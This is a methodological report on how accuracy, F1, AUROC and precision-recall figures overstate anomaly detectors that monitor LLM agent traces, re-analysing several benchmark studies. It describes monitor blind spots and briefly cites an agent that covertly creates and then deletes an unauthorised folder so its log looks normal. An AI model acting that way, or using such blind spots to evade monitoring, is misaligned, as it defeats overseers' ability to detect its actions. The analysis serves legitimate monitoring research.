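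### How the test procedure changes F1

Fourure, Javaid and colleagues (2021), in *Anomaly Detection*, measured how much F1 depends on how the test set is built. They trained a one-class support vector machine on the normal cases in a heart arrhythmia dataset of 452 cases, 14.6% of them anomalous, and then varied the test procedure. In the table, the anomaly shares and the scores for flagging every case follow from the size of the dataset.

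| Test procedure | Anomalies in test set | F1 | F1 of flagging everything | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% of the data held out for testing | 15% | 0.45 | 0.25 | 0.81 |
| The same, plus the anomalies left over from the training data | 46% | 0.72 | 0.63 | 0.81 |
| 5% held out, plus the leftover anomalies | 77% | 0.87 | 0.87 | 0.80 |
| The same, with the threshold that gives the best F1 on the test set | 77% | 0.89 | 0.87 | 0.80 |

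F1 almost doubled, although the detector became no better at separating anomalies from normal cases. Its F1 lead over flagging every case shrank from 0.20 to 0.02.

Adding the leftover anomalies to the test set is reasonable, because a one-class detector can't train on them and more anomalies give steadier estimates, but it also raises the base rate. On a dataset of network connections, the same changes raised F1 from 0.10 to 0.97, so the dataset went from the hardest of three to the easiest when ranked by F1. Fourure and colleagues conclude that F1 cannot be used to compare the difficulty of datasets.

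If a paper reports the same value for precision, detection rate and F1, the detector raised as many alerts as there were anomalies in the test set. The threshold was then probably chosen using the number of anomalies, which a team monitoring live agents doesn't know.

Two F1 scores in the same paper may use different formulas. *Content-Aware Attack Detection in LLM Agent Tool-Call Traffic* (Zavrak, 2026) tested supervised detectors on RAS-Eval, a benchmark of attacks on agents, with 605 normal and 3,797 attacked sessions. Logistic regression and a neural network called GraphSAGE both had an AUROC of 0.917, but their F1 scores were 0.920 and 0.731. Their detection and false-positive rates suggest that 0.920 is the F1 for detecting attacks and 0.731 is a macro-F1, which averages the scores for both classes. Flagging every session would give an attack F1 of about 0.93, slightly above logistic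 regression's score, even though logistic regression does help distinguish attacks from normal sessions, catching 86.5% of attacks with a false-positive rate of 12.8%.

### An accuracy of 89% on two agent systems

The study by Pathak and colleagues at IBM Research is one of the few to test an Isolation Forest on complete agent traces. They built two systems and ran them many times under different conditions.

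The first system was a stock-market assistant with three agents and nine tools, including some for looking up share prices and company transactions. The researchers wrote 525 user prompts and ran each with three language models and three system prompts, the instructions that tell an agent how to work. One system prompt was deliberately vague, one was well structured, and one added strict rules and examples. They ran the second system, a research and writing assistant with nine agents and six tools, on 112 prompts.

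Pathak and colleagues report 4,275 stock-market traces, but their 1,804 normal and 2,921 anomalous traces add up to 4,725. Since 4,725 also equals 525 × 3 × 3, 4,275 is probably a typing error. About 62% of these traces are anomalous, compared with 64% of the 894 traces from the writing assistant.

They described each trace with 16 features and used 70% of the traces for training, 15% for validation and 15% for testing. XGBoost, a supervised method that combines many decision trees, learned from traces labelled as normal or anomalous. Two one-class detectors, an Isolation Forest and support vector data description (SVDD), modelled only normal behaviour. SVDD draws a tight boundary around normal data. K-means, an unsupervised method, grouped similar traces and treated small or sparse groups as anomalies.

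The Isolation Forest had an accuracy of 89.1% on the stock-market traces and 88.9% on the writing traces. These figures don't show how often it raised a false alarm, but that can be calculated from the published results. The stock-market test set had 709 traces (15% of 4,725), of which 438 were anomalies and 271 were normal. The forest's detection rate of 0.9680 means that it caught 424 anomalies. Its precision of 0.8706 means that it raised 487 alerts, so 63 were false alarms. These counts reproduce the published accuracy exactly, and the same method works for the other detectors.

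| Detector | Stock: accuracy | Stock: anomalies caught (of 438) | Stock: normal traces flagged (of 271) | Writing: accuracy | Writing: anomalies caught (of 86) | Writing: normal traces flagged (of 49) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| XGBoost | 98.0% | 425 | 1 | 94.8% | 85 | 6 |
| SVDD | 96.5% | 422 | 9 | 89.6% | 84 | 12 |
| Isolation Forest | 89.1% | 424 | 63 | 88.9% | 79 | 8 |
| K-means | 85.3% | 418 | 84 | 83.0% | 70 | 7 |
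| Flagging everything | 61.8% | 438 | 271 | 63.7% | 86 | 49 |

On the stock-market traces, the Isolation Forest and SVDD caught almost the same number of anomalies, but the Isolation Forest had a false-positive rate of 23%, compared with 3% for SVDD. Their accuracies differ by only seven percentage points because normal traces make up 38% of the test set.

The gap would be much wider for an agent that usually works. If both detectors kept the same detection and false-positive rates at a base rate of 5%, SVDD's accuracy would be 97% and the isolation forest's would be 78%, while a detector that never raised an alert would score 95%.

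The writing assistant's results don't show which of the two detectors is better. SVDD had the higher accuracy, but only by one trace out of 135. Its false-positive rate was also higher this time, at 24% against 16% for the forest. With only 49 normal traces, the 95% confidence intervals for those rates overlap, at about 15% to 38% for SVDD and 9% to 29% for the forest.

K-means did worst on both systems. It flags data points in small or sparse groups as anomalies, but anomalies were the majority in these datasets, so the result is little evidence of how it would do on a live agent.

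### Labels that restate the features

A trace counted as anomalous if it contained a repeated call (a cycle), a recorded error or a departure from the expected path (drift). The features included the total number of steps and the number of distinct steps. If these features count agent and tool calls, the total exceeds the distinct number exactly when the trace contains a cycle, so the cycle criterion can be computed directly from the features.

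A rule that compares the two numbers would therefore catch all 1,484 stock-market traces with cycles, which make up 51% of the anomalies. It would raise no false alarms, because the labelling rule labels every such trace an anomaly. Part of the detectors' task was thus to relearn the labelling rule, which may be why step and tool counts influenced their decisions so much.

This rule also shows how F1 can mislead. It has perfect precision, but its F1 is only 0.67, while flagging everything scores 0.76.

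The detectors also caught anomalies that had no cycle. The test set had about 216 of these, and SVDD caught about 93% of them even if all 16 of its misses were in this group. But some of these traces contained recorded errors, which ordinary logging software would also report.

SVDD missed 16 anomalies, including all 13 that XGBoost missed, and Pathak and colleagues attribute these misses to traces with drift but no cycle or error. They don't report how many such traces there were, but their other counts give a range. In the full dataset, 1,484 traces had cycles and 1,245 had errors. If no trace had both, only 192 anomalies had drift alone, or about 29 in the test set, and SVDD caught about 45% of them. If every trace with an error also had a cycle, the test set had about 216 drift-only anomalies and SVDD caught 93% of them.

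A detector could therefore catch 96% of all failures and still miss more than half of those that leave no obvious sign. Reporting the detection rate separately for pure drift would show whether this happened, and would need no new data.

### What the tuning and the comparison with people leave out

Pathak and colleagues chose the detectors' settings by grid search, trying many combinations and keeping the one that did best on the validation set. For the stock-market assistant, that set had about as many traces as the test set, so it contained roughly 438 labelled anomalies. The one-class detectors learned from normal traces, but choosing their settings relied on those anomalies, so the study doesn't show how well the detectors would do for a team without labelled anomalies.

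The tuning may also help explain the forest's many false alarms. When 62% of the validation traces are anomalies, a loose threshold lowers accuracy only a little. The same search on a validation set with 5% anomalies would probably have produced a stricter threshold.

Each stock-market prompt produced nine traces. If some of them were in the training set and others in the test set, a supervised detector could learn which prompts tend to go wrong instead of what a failure looks like. Pathak and colleagues don't report keeping all traces of a prompt in the same set.

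A detector can score much higher when the same tasks appear in both training and test data. In Zavrak's results, a detector that used only tool names, response lengths and a numerical code for each call's arguments had an AUROC of 0.898 when the traces were divided at random, but 0.640 when no task appeared in both sets. With embeddings of the text, the drop was smaller, from 0.992 to 0.891. Shared tasks affect one-class detectors less because these don't learn from labelled failures, but they would still recognise normal runs more easily if they had seen the prompt in training.

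Pathak and colleagues also say that XGBoost and SVDD outperform the agreement between their two annotators, which was 97.6% for the stock-market traces and 80.6% for the writing traces. But these percentages are values of Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement beyond what chance would produce:

κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ),

where pₒ is the share of traces on which the annotators agree and pₑ is the share on which they would agree by chance. When about 62% of the traces are anomalous, two people who label at random in those proportions agree 53% of the time. A kappa of 0.976 then corresponds to agreement on 98.9% of traces, and for the writing assistant a kappa of 0.806 corresponds to about 91%.

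On this scale, XGBoost scored slightly below the annotators for the stock-market assistant (98.0%) and above them for the writing assistant (94.8%). SVDD scored below them on both (96.5% and 89.6%). XGBoost's accuracy measures agreement with labels that the annotators helped to produce, so its higher score for the writing assistant doesn't mean that it judged traces better than people.

The disagreement also limits how precisely anyone can rank the detectors. If the annotators disagreed on 9% of the writing traces, about 12 labels in a test set of 135 are open to dispute. SVDD made only one fewer error on that set than the Isolation Forest, 14 compared with 15.

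High agreement doesn't guarantee correct labels either, since both annotators relied on the same records. *Specification-based Security Evaluation of Real-World Agents Tool-Calling under Long-Horizon Context Tasks* (Fu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes an agent that runs a harmless-looking script while editing a document. The script secretly creates an unauthorised folder, and a later step deletes it. The log shows only that the agent ran the script, so anyone labelling the run from its log would call it normal, and a detector's alert would count as a false positive.

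### Trajectory Guard and failures written by GPT-5

The sequence model in *Trajectory Guard*, a "Siamese recurrent autoencoder", had an F1 of 0.92. "Siamese" refers to its two branches. One converts the task description into 128 numbers, v_t. The other compresses the steps of the trace into another 128 numbers, v_s, and then rebuilds the steps from v_s.

Training minimises the sum

L = L_contrastive + 0.5 × L_reconstruction.

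The reconstruction term is the squared error of the rebuilt steps. The contrastive term compares each task with its own trace and with traces from other tasks:

L_contrastive = max(0, d(v_t, v_s) − d(v_t, v_s′) + 1),

where d is a distance and v_s′ represents a trace from another task. It is zero once the task's own trace is closer than the other trace by at least 1. The training batches contain 16 tasks, so each task has 15 mismatched traces for comparison. This lets the network learn what a mismatch looks like without any labelled failures. On validation data, the contrastive term alone gave an F1 of 0.82, and adding the reconstruction term raised it to 0.92.

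The training data were 5,752 good traces from two public collections. One contains plain-language commands for businesses such as banks and telephone companies, and the other contains structured tool calls. The main test used 1,000 other good traces and 836 that GPT-5 had inserted bad steps into, so the base rate of bad traces was 45.5%.

The false-positive rates in the next table are calculated from the published precision and detection rates, assuming the test used all 1,836 traces. They are accurate to within about three percentage points.

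| Detector | F1 | Altered traces flagged | Good traces flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini Flash 1.5, prompted | 0.95 | 98% | 6% |
| Trajectory Guard | 0.92 | 91% | 5% |
| GPT-4o mini, prompted | 0.92 | 97% | 10% |
| DeepSeek v3.2, prompted | 0.85 | 94% | 23% |
| Phi-3-mini, prompted | 0.81 | 82% | 17% |
| Variational autoencoder | 0.69 | 57% | 8% |
| Flagging everything | 0.63 | 100% | 100% |
| One-class support vector machine | 0.55 | 71% | 73% |
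| Isolation Forest | 0.53 | 70% | 78% |

The rebuilt rates differ widely between the variational autoencoder, the support vector machine and the Isolation Forest, although *Trajectory Guard* treats all three as failing on this task. The variational autoencoder missed 43% of the altered traces, but it flagged them about seven times as often as good ones, so it could partly tell the two apart. Its F1 makes it look almost useless, because the score is only 0.06 higher than flagging every trace would give.

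The Isolation Forest did slightly worse than guessing because it flagged good traces more often than altered ones, which a low F1 score alone would not show. One possible reason is that its input was the average embedding of each trace's steps. Altered traces have more steps, and an average over more steps tends to lie closer to the centre of the data, where a forest gives low anomaly scores.

Trajectory Guard's result is much better than any trivial baseline. Its advantage over the language models is harder to judge, because its threshold was chosen to maximize F1 on validation traces that GPT-5 had altered in the same way as the test traces, whereas the language models received only a general instruction to look for steps that were irrelevant, contradictory or out of order.

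The larger question is whether GPT-5's alterations resemble real failures. The instructions asked GPT-5 to insert steps that were plausible in form but wrong for the task, so every altered trace should be longer than its original. Suppose that good traces have two to eight steps, with each length equally common, and that GPT-5 adds one, two or three steps equally often. A rule that flags every trace with six or more steps would catch 71% of the altered traces and 43% of the good ones, using only their length. Trajectory Guard raises more false alarms on long traces, so length affects its score. Replacing steps instead of adding them would remove this difference in length.

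Many real failures add no steps. The support agent that looks up the wrong customer's order takes the usual three steps, and an agent that stops too early takes fewer. An F1 of 0.92 on inserted steps is weak evidence of how well the detector would catch either failure.

*Trajectory Guard* acknowledges that relying on failures made by GPT-5 "risks circularity". The same concern applies to *TrajAD*, which also creates its anomalies by altering good traces. An advantage of altered traces is that the tester knows exactly what is wrong with each one, but a detector may respond to signs of editing that real failures don't share.

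### Detection rates without normal traces

To address this concern, *Trajectory Guard* also used two external collections of failures. Its detector caught 86% of 3,802 attacked traces from RAS-Eval and 92% of 184 failed runs from Who&When, Zhang and colleagues' dataset in which experts located the decisive errors. The two collections supplied 83% of the anomalies in the test set.

*Trajectory Guard* included no normal traces in either collection, so there could be no false positives and the paper reports only the detection rate. The paper argues that missed failures are more dangerous than false alarms. That may be true, but a detector that flagged every trace would have had a 100% detection rate on both collections. Gemini Flash 1.5 and DeepSeek caught all 184 failures from Who&When, but these results don't show whether they recognised the failures or would have flagged successful runs too.

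The external traces also differ from the training data in ways unrelated to failure. The Who&When runs come from teams of agents answering research questions, often with a web browser, and some logs were so long that Zhang and colleagues limited how many they included. A detector trained on short lists of commands to a telephone company could flag any such run as unusual, whether or not it succeeded.

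Abbasi and colleagues observed this effect in a supervised detector that used tool counts and other behavioural features. When a field of work, such as medicine or coding, was missing from the training data, the detector's false-positive rate on that field was between 50% and 72%, compared with 12% to 32% when the field was included. The unfamiliar tools raised the scores of both attacked and normal traces, so the detection rate rose too. On a test set with only attacks, the detector would have appeared to improve.

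Normal sessions were available for at least one of the two collections, since Zavrak extracted 605 from RAS-Eval. They would be an imperfect comparison because the attacked sessions all came from one language model and the normal ones from eight. A detector could partly tell them apart by writing style. Fu and colleagues have since rebuilt the benchmark with 200 normal tasks and 800 attack tasks, so a test can measure both false alarms and missed attacks.

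Who&When contains only failures because Zhang and colleagues kept only the runs that gave wrong answers. Running the same teams of agents on questions they can answer would supply normal traces. 200 of these traces would be enough to estimate the false-positive rate to within about seven percentage points, which is precise enough to distinguish a detector that recognises failures from one that flags anything unfamiliar.

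## What does an AUROC figure establish?

AUROC avoids two problems with accuracy and F1. It doesn't depend on a threshold, and it stays the same when anomalies become rarer, as long as the score distributions for anomalies and normal cases don't change. For the same reasons, a high AUROC doesn't show that a detector would produce useful alerts.

### How scores become a curve

Suppose a detector scores eight of the support agent's runs. The three anomalous runs score 0.9, 0.7 and 0.4, and the five normal runs score 0.8, 0.5, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1. Lowering the threshold flags more runs.

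| Threshold | Anomalies flagged | Normal runs flagged | Detection rate | False-positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 1 | 0 | 33% | 0% |
| 0.8 | 1 | 1 | 33% | 20% |
| 0.7 | 2 | 1 | 67% | 20% |
| 0.5 | 2 | 2 | 67% | 40% |
| 0.4 | 3 | 2 | 100% | 40% |
| 0.1 | 3 | 5 | 100% | 100% |

The receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve plots the detection rate against the false-positive rate. The area under it, the AUROC, is 0.2 × 1/3 + 0.2 × 2/3 + 0.6 × 1 = 0.80. Counting pairs gives the same answer, because the anomalous run scores higher in 12 of the 15 pairs of one anomalous and one normal run.

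AUROC depends only on the order of the scores. Squaring a set of non-negative scores would leave the ROC curve unchanged, so AUROC can't show whether a threshold chosen on last month's runs will suit next month's.

If normal runs became ten times as common and kept the same scores, both rates in the table would stay the same, and so would the AUROC. But a threshold of 0.7 would produce ten false alarms for every two correct ones, up from one false alarm for every two.

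The condition about scores matters because adding easy negative cases can raise AUROC. Richardson, Trevizani and colleagues (2024), in *The receiver operating characteristic curve accurately assesses imbalanced datasets*, tested a model that predicts which parts of an antibody bind to their target. Adding randomly chosen negative cases to the test set didn't affect AUROC, but adding copies of the lowest-scoring negative case pushed it towards 1. The same could happen in a test of agents. Suppose a detector has an AUROC of 0.80, and a tester adds nine trivial normal runs, such as automatic greetings, for every normal run already in the test set. If all the new runs score below every anomaly, the AUROC rises to 0.1 × 0.80 + 0.9 × 1 = 0.98, although the detector is no better at the difficult cases.

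### What an AUROC of 0.95 means for false alarms

AUROC is also the average detection rate over all false-positive rates from 0% to 100%, so rates below 1% get only a hundredth of the weight. If a detector catches no anomalies when it flags fewer than 1% of normal runs, and all of them when it flags 1% or more, its AUROC is 0.99.

A less extreme case is easier to compare with real detectors. Suppose the scores of normal runs and of anomalies both follow bell curves with the same spread, and the averages are δ standard deviations apart. Then

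AUROC = Φ(δ/√2) and detection rate = Φ(δ − z),

where Φ(x) is the share of a standard bell curve below x, and z is the threshold, measured in standard deviations above the normal average. For an AUROC of 0.95, δ is 2.33. A false-positive rate of 1% also requires a threshold of 2.33, which is exactly the average score of an anomaly, so the detector catches half of the anomalies. At a false-positive rate of 0.1%, z is 3.09 and the detection rate is 22%.

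| AUROC | Detected at 10% false positives | Detected at 1% | Detected at 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 46% | 13% | 3% |
| 0.90 | 70% | 30% | 10% |
| 0.95 | 85% | 50% | 22% |
| 0.99 | 98% | 83% | 58% |

Real score distributions often have other shapes, and two detectors with the same AUROC can then behave very differently. Saito and Rehmsmeier (2015) simulated two such detectors in *The Precision-Recall Plot Is More Informative than the ROC Plot*. In detector A, most normal cases score low and the anomalies are spread evenly over the whole range. In detector B, the normal cases are spread evenly and most anomalies score high. The figures below follow from the formulas for these distributions.

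| | Detector A | Detector B |
|---|---|---|
| AUROC | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Detection rate at 1% false positives | 32% | 4% |
| Detection rate at 50% false positives | 84% | 94% |
| Partial AUROC up to 10% false positives, rescaled | 0.71 | 0.57 |
| Precision-recall area, one anomaly per normal case | 0.84 | 0.74 |
| Precision-recall area, one anomaly per ten normal cases | 0.51 | 0.23 |

Detector A is far better for a team that can review only a few alerts, while B is better for one that would accept flagging half of all normal runs. A team running a busy support agent is very unlikely to accept that many false alarms.

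### Measures that focus on the highest scores

The simplest alternative to AUROC is the detection rate at a fixed false-positive rate. This is directly useful in practice, but measuring it at a low false-positive rate requires many normal cases. Pathak and colleagues had 271 normal traces in their larger test set, so one false alarm meant a false-positive rate of 0.37%, and they couldn't have measured the detection rate at 0.1%.

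Partial AUROC is the area under the ROC curve up to a chosen false-positive rate. The usual rescaling, the McClish correction, sets chance to 0.5 and perfect detection to 1. Partial AUROC, like the full AUROC, doesn't depend on the base rate. Richardson and colleagues recommend it when only the highest-scoring cases matter, and suggest changing the false-positive-rate cutoff only by factors of ten so that results from different studies remain comparable.

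A precision-recall curve plots precision against the detection rate. The area under it is roughly the average of the precision values obtained by using each anomaly's score as the threshold. In the eight-run example, precision is 1, 2/3 and 3/5 at the three anomalies, which gives an area of 0.76. With ten times as many normal runs, the area would be 0.43. Random guessing gives an area equal to the base rate, so a reader needs to know the base rate to interpret the figure.

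### Is precision-recall area better for rare anomalies?

Saito and Rehmsmeier argue that a ROC curve can make a detector look good even when most of its alerts would be false. They tested programs that search a worm's genome for one kind of gene, using 13,555 candidates, of which 111 were real genes. RNAmicro had the highest AUROC, 0.886, but its precision-recall area was only 0.054. MiRFinder had a lower AUROC, 0.772, but a larger precision-recall area, 0.106. Random guessing would give a precision-recall area of 0.008, so both programs did better than chance, but most of their predictions would still have been false.

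Richardson and colleagues reply that the ROC curve doesn't obscure precision, because anyone who knows the base rate can calculate it from the curve. In one of their simulations, the same point on the ROC curve had a precision of 0.87 when 10% of cases were positive and 0.39 when 1% were. The area under the precision-recall curve depends on both the quality of the detector and the composition of the test set, and they found that subtracting the base rate or dividing by it doesn't separate the two effects.

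McDermott, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *A Closer Look at AUROC and AUPRC under Class Imbalance*, show how the two areas differ mathematically. If t is the score of a randomly chosen anomaly and π is the base rate, then

AUROC = 1 − E[FPR(t)] and AUPRC = 1 − (1 − π) × E[FPR(t) / F(t)],

where AUPRC is the precision-recall area, E is the average over anomalies, and F(t) is the share of all cases that score above t. Dividing by F(t) gives false positives more weight near the top of the ranking, where F(t) is small. Suppose an anomaly ranks just below a normal case. Swapping the two raises AUROC by the same amount wherever they are in the ranking, but it raises AUPRC more when they are near the top.

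McDermott and colleagues recommend AUPRC when false positives do much more harm than missed cases, and AUROC when misses are worse or nobody yet knows how people will use the detector. They found 424 papers claiming that AUPRC is better for imbalanced data. Of these, 167 gave no source for the claim, and another 135 cited only papers that don't make it.

The two measures often rank detectors in the same order. *Resolving power* (2023) notes that they can rank two detectors differently only when the detectors' curves cross. It also warns that precision-recall curves are imprecise when the sample is small and anomalies are rare. Many tests of agents meet both conditions.

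For a team with a fixed number of analysts, the most useful figure is the detection rate at a false-positive rate those analysts can handle. The team can calculate precision from these two rates and the base rate of anomalies for its own agent, which probably differs from the test set's.

### Escape rooms with known answers

MAADBench, Ma and colleagues' escape-room benchmark, uses AUROC as its main measure. One of its rooms contains two notes, each with two short programs. The second note is a decoy, because one of its programs has mismatched brackets and can't run. Running the programs in the first note gives 16, and the benchmark adds 1,000,000 to that. According to a hint, the agents must then add the result, in kelvins, to a thermometer reading. One of the room's two thermometers must be fake, because it reads −218 °C in a comfortable room. The other reads 88 °C, so the correct answer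 is 1,000,104 °C.

The software that generates a room also has the right answer at each stage, so it can label every action as a success or a failure without human annotators or a language model as judge. In the hardest rooms, solving one puzzle can permanently lock another, so the agents also have to plan the order in which they solve them.

Ma and colleagues generated 200 rooms and ran agents in them on five backbone models: Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Opus 4.8, DeepSeek-R1, GPT-4.1 and GPT-5.4. This produced 5,200 traces and cost $394. Agents on Claude Opus 4.8 completed 48% of their rooms, compared with 17% for agents on GPT-4.1. The researchers tested 25 detectors on a subset of 17,180 actions, of which 19.7% were failures.

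The table shows some of the results. The detection and false-positive rates are derived from the published F1 and balanced accuracy. Balanced accuracy is the average of the detection rate and the share of normal actions that the detector does not flag.

| Detector | Training | AUROC | Accuracy | Failures flagged | Normal actions flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| XGBoost | Supervised | 0.878 | 85% | 59% | 9% |
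| DeepSAD | Labels for 5% of failures | 0.803 | 82% | 49% | 11% |
| DOMINANT | One-class | 0.702 | 74% | 27% | 16% |
| One-class support vector machine | One-class | 0.600 | 75% | 29% | 15% |
| Gemma 4 E4B, prompted without examples | Unsupervised | 0.596 | 76% | 33% | 15% |
| Isolation Forest | Unsupervised | 0.543 | 74% | 28% | 16% |
| Autoencoder | One-class | 0.511 | 75% | 30% | 15% |
| Random guessing | – | 0.494 | 71% | 18% | 18% |

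The Isolation Forest's AUROC is slightly but significantly above chance, while the autoencoder's is not. Never raising an alert would have been right about 80% of the time, more often than any of the unsupervised or one-class detectors. (The published accuracy and F1 values fit together only if about 18% of the test actions were failures, in which case never raising an alert would score 82%.)

XGBoost's lead may be partly an artefact of how Ma and colleagues split the data. They assigned individual actions at random to the training and test sets, so actions from the same run can appear in both.

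### A threshold that uses the answers

Ma and colleagues turned scores into alerts by flagging as many actions as there were failures in the test set. The published F1 therefore equals the detection rate. This choice doesn't affect AUROC, but every other column in the table depends on knowing the number of failures in advance.

A team watching live agents would have to guess that number. The published rates show how the detectors compare when each raises the same number of alerts, but a detector in live use could do much worse than those rates.

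A detector can have a much higher AUROC than another without producing better alerts. DOMINANT, an autoencoder that rebuilds a graph of which agent passed what to which, has an AUROC of 0.702, against 0.511 for the plain autoencoder. But it caught 27% of failures and the plain autoencoder caught 30%, with nearly equal false-positive rates. DOMINANT's advantage must therefore come from how it ranks the actions that neither detector flags at this threshold. It may, for example, give very low scores to kinds of action that almost never fail.

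### Pooling different kinds of step

A detector can raise its AUROC over all steps together by recognising the kind of step rather than the fault. Suppose half of the support agent's steps are order lookups, which fail 10% of the time, and half are refund calculations, which fail 60% of the time. A detector that scores every refund calculation 1 and every lookup 0 has an AUROC of about 0.77 over all steps, even though it can't tell which calculations are wrong. Within each kind of step, all scores are equal, so the AUROC is 0.5.

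Across all steps, flagging every refund calculation catches 0.30 / 0.35 = 86% of failures and flags 0.20 / 0.65 = 31% of correct steps. For a score with only two values, the AUROC is (1 + detection rate − false-positive rate) / 2, which gives 0.77 here. A list of average failure rates would perform as well as this detector.

This effect could be large in MAADBench. Every puzzle requires five kinds of action, and their failure rates in the detector tests were 0.5%, 3.5%, 8.1%, 24.0% and 42.7%. If the five kinds were equally common, scoring each action only by the failure rate of its kind would give an AUROC of about 0.82. Only three of the 25 detectors did better than that on the full set of actions, and all three were supervised.

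Ma and colleagues report AUROC over all actions in one table and for each of the seven kinds of action in another. They don't compare the two sets of figures, but this report does so below.

| Detector | All actions together | Average within each kind |
|---|---|---|
| XGBoost | 0.88 | 0.78 |
| DeepSAD | 0.80 | 0.69 |
| DOMINANT | 0.70 | 0.45 |
| One-class support vector machine | 0.60 | 0.61 |
| Isolation Forest | 0.54 | 0.53 |
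| Autoencoder | 0.51 | 0.59 |
| Local outlier factor | 0.38 | 0.58 |

DOMINANT was the best one-class detector over all actions, but most of its apparent ability to detect anomalies probably came from differences between kinds of action. XGBoost's AUROC also fell, but 0.78 is still well above chance.

Pooling can also lower the AUROC of a detector that ranks actions well within each kind. The autoencoder and local outlier factor both did better within kinds than overall, probably because they gave high scores to unusual kinds of action that rarely fail. The autoencoder did worse than the Isolation Forest on the pooled figure but better on the within-kind figure, so a team choosing between them would pick a different one depending on which figure it used.

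Which column to use depends on how the team sets its thresholds. The pooled figure describes the ranking the team would use if it sets one threshold for all steps, but the within-kind figure is more relevant if it sets a separate threshold for each kind of step. However, the within-kind figure is an average that gives every kind equal weight, including the check for whether a puzzle is solved. This check fails so rarely that each test set probably contained only a few failures, and XGBoost's AUROC on it had a standard deviation of 0.33 across data splits.

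Switching to the area under the precision-recall curve (AUPRC) wouldn't solve the problem. McDermott and colleagues simulated two groups with base rates of 5% and 1% and repeatedly adjusted the scores to increase the overall AUPRC. This mainly improved the ranking within the group with more positives, and in the more realistic version of the experiment it made the ranking within the other group worse. A team that chose a detector for the support agent by AUPRC might end up with one that ranks refund calculations well and lookups badly.

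### Results for different backbones

Pooling across backbones causes a similar problem. Over the full set of traces, agents running on DeepSeek-R1 failed at 31.6% of their actions and agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 at 10.9%. With equal numbers of actions from all five backbones, a score that only identified the backbone would have an AUROC of about 0.62, which is higher than that of any unsupervised detector in the study.

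Ma and colleagues therefore calculated AUROC separately for each backbone. Failures were generally easier to detect when agents ran on DeepSeek-R1 and harder when they ran on the two GPT models. Prompted language models were the least consistent detectors. The AUROC of one version of Gemma 4, given six labelled examples, differed by almost 0.38 between backbones. Detectors trained on labelled failures were much steadier, but their training data included failures from all five backbones. The test therefore doesn't show how well they would work on a backbone missing from that data, as when a team has just changed its model.

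### Planning errors and silent failures

Of the seven kinds of action, choosing which puzzle to solve next had the lowest average AUROC, at 0.51. Ma and colleagues conclude that detectors perform poorly on failures of long-term reasoning. But the average combines opposite results. XGBoost reached 0.87 on these choices, well above its 0.72 on solving clues, while Gemma 4 E4B, prompted without examples, scored 0.19. An AUROC that far below 0.5 means that the detector usually ranks failures as more normal than successes. Reversing its scores would give 0.81, so they do contain information about failures, but a team would need labelled failures to know that the scores should be reversed.

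The comparison of silent and "loud" failures is also hard to interpret. Silent failures occur in puzzles that the agents go on to solve, and loud ones in puzzles left unsolved. Loud failures were often harder than silent ones for unsupervised and one-class detectors to detect. Supervised detectors did better on loud failures, with AUROCs of 0.80 to 0.88. Ma and colleagues suggest that an action can ruin a puzzle and still look plausible by itself. However, wrong choices of puzzle were always silent and wrong final readings were always loud, so the comparison is partly between different kinds of action. Failures to solve a clue can be silent or loud, so calculating a separate AUROC for each type, using only these failures, would remove this difference.

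### First and last errors in a chain

One error often leads to others, and the detectors' average detection rate was highest for errors in the middle of such chains. Ma and colleagues compared the rate at each position in the chain with the rate for all failures of the same kinds of action. For supervised detectors, the rate for errors in the middle was 12 percentage points above this baseline. The rate for the first error was up to 4 points below it, depending on the type of training.

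The results for individual detectors vary much more than these averages.

| Detector | First error | Middle errors | Last error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Isolation Forest | 41% | 67% | 5% |
| Autoencoder | 42% | 62% | 10% |
| DOMINANT | 53% | 40% | 2% |
| XGBoost | 38% | 65% | 67% |

The Isolation Forest caught two-thirds of the middle errors but almost none of the last ones. A likely reason is that the last error in a chain is usually a wrong final reading, since earlier mistakes tend to carry through to it. If the forest gives all final readings low scores, a single threshold for all action types will rarely flag one, right or wrong. XGBoost, by contrast, had learned from labelled examples that final readings often fail.

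A separate threshold for final readings would make the forest flag more of them, but most of the additional alerts would be about as good as random picks, because the forest's AUROC among final readings alone was 0.53.

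## How many false alarms does a given detection rate cost?

An agent that works well produces far more normal runs than anomalous ones, and the false-positive rate applies to every normal run. False alarms can therefore outnumber real alerts many times over, even when the detector classifies most runs correctly.

Suppose the support agent completes 10,000 runs a day, and 10 of them are anomalous. In the tests by Pathak and colleagues, SVDD caught 96.4% of the anomalies and flagged 3.3% of the normal stock-market traces. At those rates, it would catch nine or ten of the 10 anomalies and flag about 330 of the 9,990 normal runs. The Isolation Forest flagged 23% of the normal traces, so it would raise about 2,300 false alarms to catch the same number of anomalies.

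### Why precision falls when anomalies are rare

Flagged anomalies make up a share π × TPR of all runs, and flagged normal runs make up a share (1 − π) × FPR. Precision is the first share divided by the sum of both. Dividing the first share by the second gives a ratio that is easier to work with:

real alerts / false alarms = π / (1 − π) × TPR / FPR.

At a base rate of 1%, the first factor is 1/99. SVDD's rates make the second factor 29, so there are 29 real alerts for every 99 false ones, and precision is about 23%. For the Isolation Forest, the second factor is 4.2 and precision is about 4%.

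Raising the detection rate from 70% to 100% multiplies the ratio of true to false alerts by only 1.4, while cutting the false-positive rate from 1% to 0.1% multiplies it by ten. For half of the alerts to be real, the false-positive rate has to be about as low as the base rate.

A test set made up mostly of failures overstates how precise a detector would be where failures are rare. Naagarajan and Streif (2026), in *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution*, tested a detector on agents that serve simulated airline and retail customers. Its score combines tool errors with two distances from successful runs, one for the model's activations and one for the text. At a false-positive rate of 10%, it caught 63% of failures and 97.8% of its alerts were correct, but 144 of the 165 runs were failures. Naagarajan and Streif calculate that precision would fall to 25% if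 5% of runs failed and to 6% if 1% did.

*StepShield* (2026), a benchmark of monitors for rogue agents, makes the same calculation for a base rate of 8.1%. A language model acting as judge would have a precision of 60%, compared with 9% for a pattern-matching rule. The rule's precision is so low because it flagged 78% of normal cases. Many working agents probably go wrong less often than the 8.1% that *StepShield* calls realistic. At a base rate of 1%, the judge's precision would be 15%.

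| Detector | Detection rate | False-positive rate | Precision at 5% anomalies | At 1% | At 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SVDD (Pathak and colleagues) | 96.4% | 3.3% | 60% | 23% | 3% |
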